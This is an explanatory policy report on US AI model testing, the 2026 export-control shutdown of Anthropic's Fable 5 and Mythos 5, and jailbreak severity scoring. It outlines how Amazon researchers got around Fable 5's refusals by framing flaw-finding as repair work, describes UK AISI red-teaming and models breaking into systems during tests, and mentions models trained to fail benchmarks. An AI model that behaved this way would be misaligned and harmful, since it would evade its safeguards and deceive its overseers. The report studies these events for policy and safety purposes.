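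Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that brings legal cases against what it considers abuses of executive power, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone request federal records but allows agencies to withhold some, such as classified papers and trade secrets. Hale (2026) reported the suit on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, along with the suspicion that the government could use a secret testing process to hide manipulation and corruption. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But at the end of October, Cairncross's office wrote to the nonprofit that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

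The refusal prevents outsiders from ruling out the suspicion, but does not confirm it, since an honest process can also involve classified tests and company secrets. An official who favored one developer could label a rival's model as covered or steer early access toward friendly companies, and the public would have no written criteria to check the decision against.

### Secrecy, voluntary terms and the missing outside check

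The White House declined to tell Axios why it was keeping the framework private, but there are good reasons to keep at least the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the test tasks in advance could train its model on them, or train it to fail them. A hacking benchmark may also contain real software flaws that nobody has fixed, or methods that the NSA itself uses, and publishing those would help attackers. The order does let officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

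These reasons apply to the test tasks and perhaps to the threshold. They are much weaker for the rest of the framework, which is supposed to set rules for how long officials keep a model, who may handle it and how a company becomes a trusted partner. A hacker would learn little from those rules. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework.

Voluntary terms also have a practical defense. An executive order can only use powers that the president already has, and a developer that doesn't expect a ban has less reason to hide things from testers. Two companies cooperated before the framework was finished. Forlini reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, later that month. But the government had just taken Anthropic's models off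 the market, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what developers would do without that threat.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The combination is worse than either part alone because a developer could drop out, or offer two days of access instead of 30, without anyone outside knowing. If the rules were voluntary but public, everyone could see which developers had declined to follow them, and customers or Congress could ask why. Developers would at least have to obey mandatory rules, even secret ones.

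In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that advises on science policy, Mingyan (Iris) Liu argued that the NSA's double role leaves nobody with the right expertise in a position to catch mistakes, because one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Such mistakes are fairly likely, since a wrong setting or undetected cheating can easily distort a score. Other researchers can check a published evaluation for these errors, but only people with a security clearance can check a classified one, and most of them work for the agencies that ran the test.

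Liu proposed keeping the benchmark classified. The Department of War would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to check the standards and the assessments. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would be assessing. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Separately, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu acknowledged that the extra step would take time and resources.

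This would be a real improvement, though the assessors would not be fully independent. The centers she names would be free of the developers' influence, but the Department of War, which includes the NSA, could still influence them because they work under contract to it. They could still catch technical errors, because an engineer can notice a badly configured test whoever pays for the work, but they would be less useful if the department wanted a particular answer. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would be cheaper and would protect against favoritism more directly, since a company that met the criteria and was turned away could complain in public.

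### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during testing, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology leaders. They represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

The text takes up about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of checks that it recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

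- The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should also ensure that its models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
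- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord goes further than Executive Order 14409 in covering biological and chemical risks and models that act without permission, and in calling for the outside check that the NSA's process lacks. But the reports go to the company's own board, not the government, and the accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that more than a month later his administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies were complying.

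The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord's text is compatible with either view. It says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

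An auditor's value depends on who chooses and pays it and on whether anyone outside the company sees its findings. If a developer hires the auditor and only the board reads the report, the public has to trust the developer about as much as before. Such an audit could still help a board that wants the truth, because staff under pressure to release a product may not volunteer bad news. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but was not among the six signatories.

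On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). By November the White House was saying that he had formally established it and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks. It said this in response to the Associated Press's questions about CAISSI, but did not answer them.

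### Who CAISSI answers to

The Associated Press reported on November 8 that CAISI, the testing center, had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director hired in April had lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in.

The center was also moving closer to the White House. In October The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they are consistent, and the sources include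 a White House official, a senior Commerce official and two former officials.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. CAISSI has $10 million and no permanent director, so it would benefit from both. Reuters also reported that a White House official mentioned coordination problems, which are plausible given that several agencies now share the work.

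CAISSI's independence was always limited, although the Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department. It belongs to a department run by a member of the president's cabinet, and Lutnick had already used its 2025 report on DeepSeek to promote American AI. More now passes through a single office. Cairncross helped tell CAISI to stop publishing, his office refused to release the framework documents, the NSA director must consult him about the threshold, and under the reported plan some of CAISSI's senior staff answer to him. Having one coordinator may well make the system work faster, but CAISSI's testers would have to contradict their own boss if they disagreed with Cairncross about a model.

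The critics were describing a risk of tampering, not a known case. Publishing the findings would be the simplest protection, since outsiders could then challenge any that seemed doubtful.

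## Why did the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and why were the controls lifted?

Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a voluntary framework, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the license requirement the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

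Officials said they acted because of a jailbreak. Later evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor, and that some officials were at least as worried about the underlying model and who could use it.

### From the release to the shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that use its models to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 passed requests for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate work would also go to Opus 4.8.

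That week, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that it normally refused. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the finding then reached the White House almost by accident. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent that day, and added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

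Other accounts make the tip look less accidental. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Amazon would say only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump approved the decision to cut off access, according to Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

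The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no further explanation. In both accounts, Anthropic left the models up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the jailbreak was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

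### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before it exported or transferred either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The letter also warned of criminal and civil penalties.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. An agency normally has to publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments, but an "is informed" letter lets the bureau tell one company in private that it needs a license for a particular export, starting immediately. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had used such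 letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The regulations also cover "deemed exports." A company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. If a company would need a license to send technical plans to France, it would also need one to show them to a French employee in Chicago. It would not need one if the employee had a green card, because permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

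Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign. Many people also use its models through other companies' products, which pass requests along automatically. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that these included some of the researchers it might need to fix the problem. Violations could bring criminal penalties, and the company could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, wrote that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

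The rule was poorly suited to the problem officials had described. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while a British hospital would have lost access to the model.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the power to do this. Its authority is clearest when a foreigner receives a model's weights, but Anthropic's customers never get them. They send questions to the company's servers and get answers back. It is much harder to argue that a foreigner who uses a model this way has received the technology behind it.

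Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that, for the most part, it is not. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology does not amount to a "release" of it. The regulations also do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. That weakens an argument Commerce could make, that foreigners might copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay also pointed out that Commerce had justified a rule covering foreigners from everywhere partly with a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia.

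Rozenshtein found the government's position more plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Those items include some hacking tools, so an answer that helped someone build one might be an export. On that theory, a ban on all foreign access is a precaution that makes sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

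A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left judges with much less reason to rule on the challenge.

### The government's reasons, stated and reported

Trump's adviser David Sacks gave the fullest public account in a June 13 post on X, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and hoped to lift them once Anthropic had repaired the flaw. Sacks thought Anthropic was being inconsistent by calling such a bypass minor after it had lobbied to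 have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon.

Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so parts of it are second-hand. Anthropic does not dispute his central claim that it kept the model online. But if the government really allowed only 90 minutes, the offer to fix the problem meant little, because Anthropic took more than two weeks to produce and deploy its fix. It could only have withdrawn the models by the deadline. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have been enough, and that Anthropic had been "overly confident".

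Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a different motive. One unnamed person told him that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The suspicion remains unconfirmed, and Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

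Later reports described an earlier dispute that may have contributed to the cutoff. In early June, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing. It had shown the administration a list of 111, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access, according to a Washington Post story summarized in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. Officials suspected one of the newcomers, a South Korean telephone company, of ties to China.

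Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom denies any ties to China. It had seven employees there and earned about $1.9 million in the country in 2024, although other companies in its parent group have large Chinese interests. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access as soon as the White House asked, and according to Wired nobody threatened export controls at that stage. The quarrel could explain why officials distrusted Anthropic, but Anthropic had done what they wanted before June 12.

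The Post also reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to do something they were already considering. Gizmodo pointed out that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman, and the Post's account does make Amazon's tip look less decisive. However, it would explain why the directive required licenses worldwide. That requirement is a clumsy way to deal with a jailbreak, but it would give officials a say over every foreign organization that receives Mythos.

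Officials also had reasons to fear the underlying model. A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems within hours during a test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). The official did not say that the model had exploited them. Senator Mark Warner went further, saying the head of the NSA had told him that the model broke into "almost all" of the agency's classified systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* took that claim from The Economist.

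The public evidence for one version is an unnamed official's word, and for the other it is a senator's memory of a briefing. Both accounts concern what Mythos can do in a government test, and neither shows what a member of the public could get Fable 5 to do. But they are consistent with what an administration official told Axios on June 13, that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

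Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Secretary of War Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Axios quoted a source who said Anthropic had made matters worse by showing the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". These remarks are good evidence that some officials disliked Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that this dislike led to the order.

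### How well Anthropic's defense holds up

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, claimed that the safeguards were the strongest the company had ever deployed and that the reported bypass had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything.

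Good evidence supports the first claim, though Anthropic described it generously. Before the release, the company ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses. Participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to the launch post quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. Outside red-teaming companies also found none. The American government and UK AISI attacked the safeguards too in the weeks before the launch.

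UK AISI got further than the others. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on release day that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours of gaining access, they could get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

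Anthropic could still fairly say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But it also said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either "entirely benign responses" or minor findings. That is hard to reconcile with Davies's description unless weaker models would have given the same malicious answers. Anthropic's later account and the Wall Street Journal's reporting both point to Amazon as the trigger for the directive, although SiliconANGLE suggested that it might have been the British work.

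For the second claim, the most detailed outside evidence comes from Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper. The researchers had used some code with publicly known flaws and some in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems but did what looked like ordinary repair work. The researchers then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris saw this as everyday defensive work and did not think it should be called a bypass.

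Moussouris was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had asked for her opinion and she was campaigning against the controls. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her account largely agrees with Anthropic's June 30 statement, which also acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company's first statement had not mentioned this. Programmers often have to try an attack to check that a repair stops it, so Moussouris could see the code as a test even if Sacks saw it as a weapon.

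Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit in the report. Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them, and Amazon or the government could easily have exposed a false result. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could have done everything in the report with a model that was still on sale.

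Because even Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit, neither the reruns nor the report could show how far the technique could have gone. Fable 5, approached in the same way about much harder code, might have found things that weaker models miss. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. To show that it never would, the company would have had to try it on problems that only Mythos can solve, and its post describes no such test.

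About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls that was organized by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris conceded that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon paper, so the letter is mainly evidence about what other models can do. On that point the signatories went further than Anthropic, which says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. CAISI's tests also put the earlier Mythos Preview well ahead of Opus 4.8 at building exploits.

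Anthropic and US officials were to some extent talking about different dangers. Anthropic was measuring what the jailbreak had produced so far, while officials were worried about what the model might do if somebody found a better jailbreak.

### The talks and the repair

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The first round of talks ended on Monday with the controls still in place, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, although Herrera and Nolan dated the impasse to Tuesday. Press accounts said that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. By Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint way to judge how serious future jailbreaks were.

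On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "appropriate safeguards" in place and allowed a list of organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Officials released the version with fewer safeguards first, while the better protected Fable 5 stayed offline. That order makes sense if their main concern was who had access, because they could vet 100 organizations but not hundreds of millions of users.

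Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he cited the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a technology ends up with the wrong people. According to DW, in a letter seen by Reuters he also tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, such as looking for security risks and dealing with them before others pointed them out. His explanations do not show how much the promises mattered compared with the repair.

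As a fix, Anthropic trained a new classifier in cooperation with the government. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. That alone would not stop a persistent attacker, who could expect about one success in every 100 attempts if 1% got through. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors accounts for patterns of misuse. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier would handle a new one.

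The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the relaunch that coding tasks had become more restricted. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she underestimated what a classifier could block, but her second prediction was correct. The classifier's benefit is less clear, because it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws when Anthropic tested it.

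According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public has only Anthropic's account, because the administration had told CAISI in June to pause its public reports. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the Commerce Department had treated as inadequate. A published CAISI assessment would have been far more credible than statements from Anthropic, Amazon or Sacks.

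### What Anthropic promised

When it announced the return of Fable 5, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them run tests before a broad release.
- When it learns of a serious jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also let officials see its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
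- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with officials and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic said these combined existing work with new proposals, and it gave no dates or amounts. The promise of early access is in one respect broader than Executive Order 14409, which concerns only models that are good at hacking. But Anthropic did not say who would decide whether a model counts as a significant advance.

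More government access to the model might not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object. But the two sides had not agreed on how to decide whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which could help more than additional early testing.

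### Justified caution or improvised power

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for the government. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology. If officials believed that a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later, because a company can restore a service but nobody can undo an attack on a bank or take back a copied model. The officials also had only a day to decide, and the reassurance they received came mainly from a company that was preparing to go public.

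These are reasonable grounds for a short pause, but weaker grounds for 18 days of controls. Anthropic said on the first night that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and CAISI could probably have checked this within days by giving GPT-5.5 the same code.

Critics objected more to the method than to the idea of government oversight. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a writer who has supported serious attempts to regulate AI, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a trusted process for judging such risks and any proportionate remedy for those it finds. For example, officials could have asked Anthropic to block all security-related requests for a week while they studied the report, but no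 rule provided for this.

Some people thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also thought the company had invited far-reaching controls, but he still considered the directive a significant escalation in the politicization of AI.

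Two days before the directive, Amodei had published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He wanted officials to use it "in light of third-party assessment" and under rules that protect companies from favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The directive came with no published assessment or criteria, so Anthropic's objection was consistent with the essay. But the company had described its own product as a national security threat, and it had little reason to be surprised that officials took the description seriously.

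The directive may also discourage developers from being open with the government about their models, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned. Amazon reported a weakness in Fable 5, a partner's product, and a day later the government forced it off the market. Companies that find jailbreaks in future, and the developers of the affected models, may be less willing to report them as a result.

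## How can the seriousness of a safeguard failure be measured?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, said the June 12 directive followed a demonstration that someone could jailbreak Anthropic's models and remove their safeguards. This description gives little idea of how serious the case was, because UK AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system in their trends report. It would also fit a jailbreak that removed every safeguard, whereas Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do some routine security work and left its other safeguards in place.

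### Four criteria

The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting in June with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack once he knows it.
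- Discoverability is how easily he can get hold of the technique in the first place.

Anthropic later published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Assessors score a jailbreak on each criterion and add up the scores to get a level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the resulting level, but they can raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, for example if a narrow and unreliable jailbreak has led to the discovery of an unknown, critical flaw in widely used software.

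Two of the criteria involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help an experienced hacker or only a beginner. This gain is smaller if the model produces a long list of supposed flaws, most of them wrong, because only an expert could pick out the real ones. Ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker has to be at using language models.

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other qualities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

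### Scoring the Amazon finding and a universal jailbreak

The table compares the Amazon finding with an invented case in which somebody posts a short text on a public forum. Anyone who pastes the text into a model as capable as Mythos 5 can get the model to find unknown flaws, write exploits for them and attack almost any network, usually on the first try.

| Criterion | Amazon finding | Invented universal jailbreak |
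|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models on sale did the same work | Highest score |
| Breadth | Above zero, because it worked on several flaws | Highest score |
| Ease of weaponization | Fairly low, because the researchers did part of the work by hand | Highest score |
| Discoverability | Open to argument | Highest score |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The score for the Amazon finding depends almost entirely on Anthropic's reruns of the same problems on other models. Those reruns support a score of zero for what the technique produced. But an official who believed the technique would also work on much harder code could reasonably score it above zero, and the other three criteria would then count.

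Anthropic's draft gives the highest discoverability score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's researchers reported their technique privately, but they found it within days of the launch, which suggests that others could have too. Keeping one report confidential offers little protection if a criminal can find the same technique in an afternoon, so it would be safer to score how hard a technique is to rediscover.

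### Who would do the scoring

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposed jailbreak scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. That system is useful because people at different companies apply it to each other's products. But Anthropic calls the jailbreak scale an early draft, and its post names no company or agency that has agreed to use it.

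For jailbreaks rated most severe on the scale, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start putting temporary defenses in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It set no deadlines for dealing with less severe jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and it invites researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties.

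One objection is that the companies drafting the scale sell the products it would judge. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* gives some reason to worry. Adam Gleave, who wrote it with co-authors, leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. The paper reports that developers listen to findings but dispute their severity, decide alone how long a fix should take, and don't guarantee that they will act. A scale wouldn't change this if the developer still assigned the score. Capability gain is especially easy to skew, because the assessor chooses which other models to compare and how much effort to put into eliciting their capabilities.

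Still, a biased score on a public scale is easier to challenge than a bare statement that a jailbreak is "narrow" or a "national security threat". If a developer says that three other models can do the same thing, a rival or a government tester can run those models and check. The companies probably have to help write the scale, since they see most of the jailbreaks, but they don't have to apply it themselves. American or British government testers could score a disputed finding with the tools they already have.

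Even with independent scoring, comparing jailbreaks with existing tools has a weakness. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, every other company's jailbreaks become less severe, because attackers can now get the same help from that model. This reasoning is correct for any single jailbreak, but if all developers follow it, each can use the others' models to justify its own weak safeguards, and the level of help that developers leave unblocked keeps rising. Open-weight models make this worse because nobody can recall them.

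0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes a different approach. 0DIN, a bug bounty program for AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with this formula:

10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak works on, and BM is the share of tested models it works on. RT measures how well the jailbreak carries over to other subjects, and FD measures how dangerous the answers are. All four range from 0 to 1.

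Suppose a jailbreak works on only one of ten models, from one of five developers, but makes that model do anything, however dangerous. Its score is 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3), or about 6.7. Another jailbreak that works on every model and every subject but gets only mildly dangerous answers, with an FD of 0.2, scores 7.6. The formula suits a program for finding techniques the whole industry should fix. It would be a poor guide for an official deciding whether to take one exceptionally capable model off the market, because 40% of the score depends on how many developers and models are affected, and none of it measures what the attacker could have done anyway.

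### What a safety margin costs

The number of jailbreaks people find also depends on how much the developer chose to block. Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It tries to block everything in the most dangerous group, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. It also tries to block "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits or breaking into a network to test it, although security professionals do this work every day. It allows much "low-risk dual use", such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, but blocks a large fraction of it as a safety margin. The last group is harmless work such as debugging, which the classifiers are supposed to allow but sometimes block by mistake.

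Even with a good classifier, many blocked requests are harmless because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that users send a model a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 harmful requests and misses one, but it also blocks 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only about one in 203 blocked requests is harmful.

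A narrower margin might catch 95% of the harmful requests and flag only 0.5% of the harmless ones. The classifier would then miss five harmful requests and block about 5,000 harmless ones. The wider margin stops four more harmful requests but blocks about 15,000 more harmless ones, or 3,750 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile if each of the four would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not if a search engine would have given the same answers. To choose a sensible margin, the developer therefore has to know roughly how much a successful attacker would gain.

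How much harm each mistake does also matters. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, so most users get a slightly worse answer instead of none. Defenders who need the stronger model to find a difficult flaw lose the most. Anthropic says a legitimate security test differs from an attack in who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier usually can't detect either. The company plans to keep blocking the riskier work until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust. Checking users' identities could reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through, which changing the classifier's threshold cannot do.

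A wide margin also creates more opportunities for jailbreaks. In the example, each of the 19,998 harmless requests would count as a jailbreak if a user found a wording that got it past the classifier. With the narrower margin, there would be only about 5,000 such opportunities. Officials who only counted jailbreaks would therefore make the more cautious developer look worse. But they would be right to ask whether a wording that gets a harmless request through also works on a harmful one.

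### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

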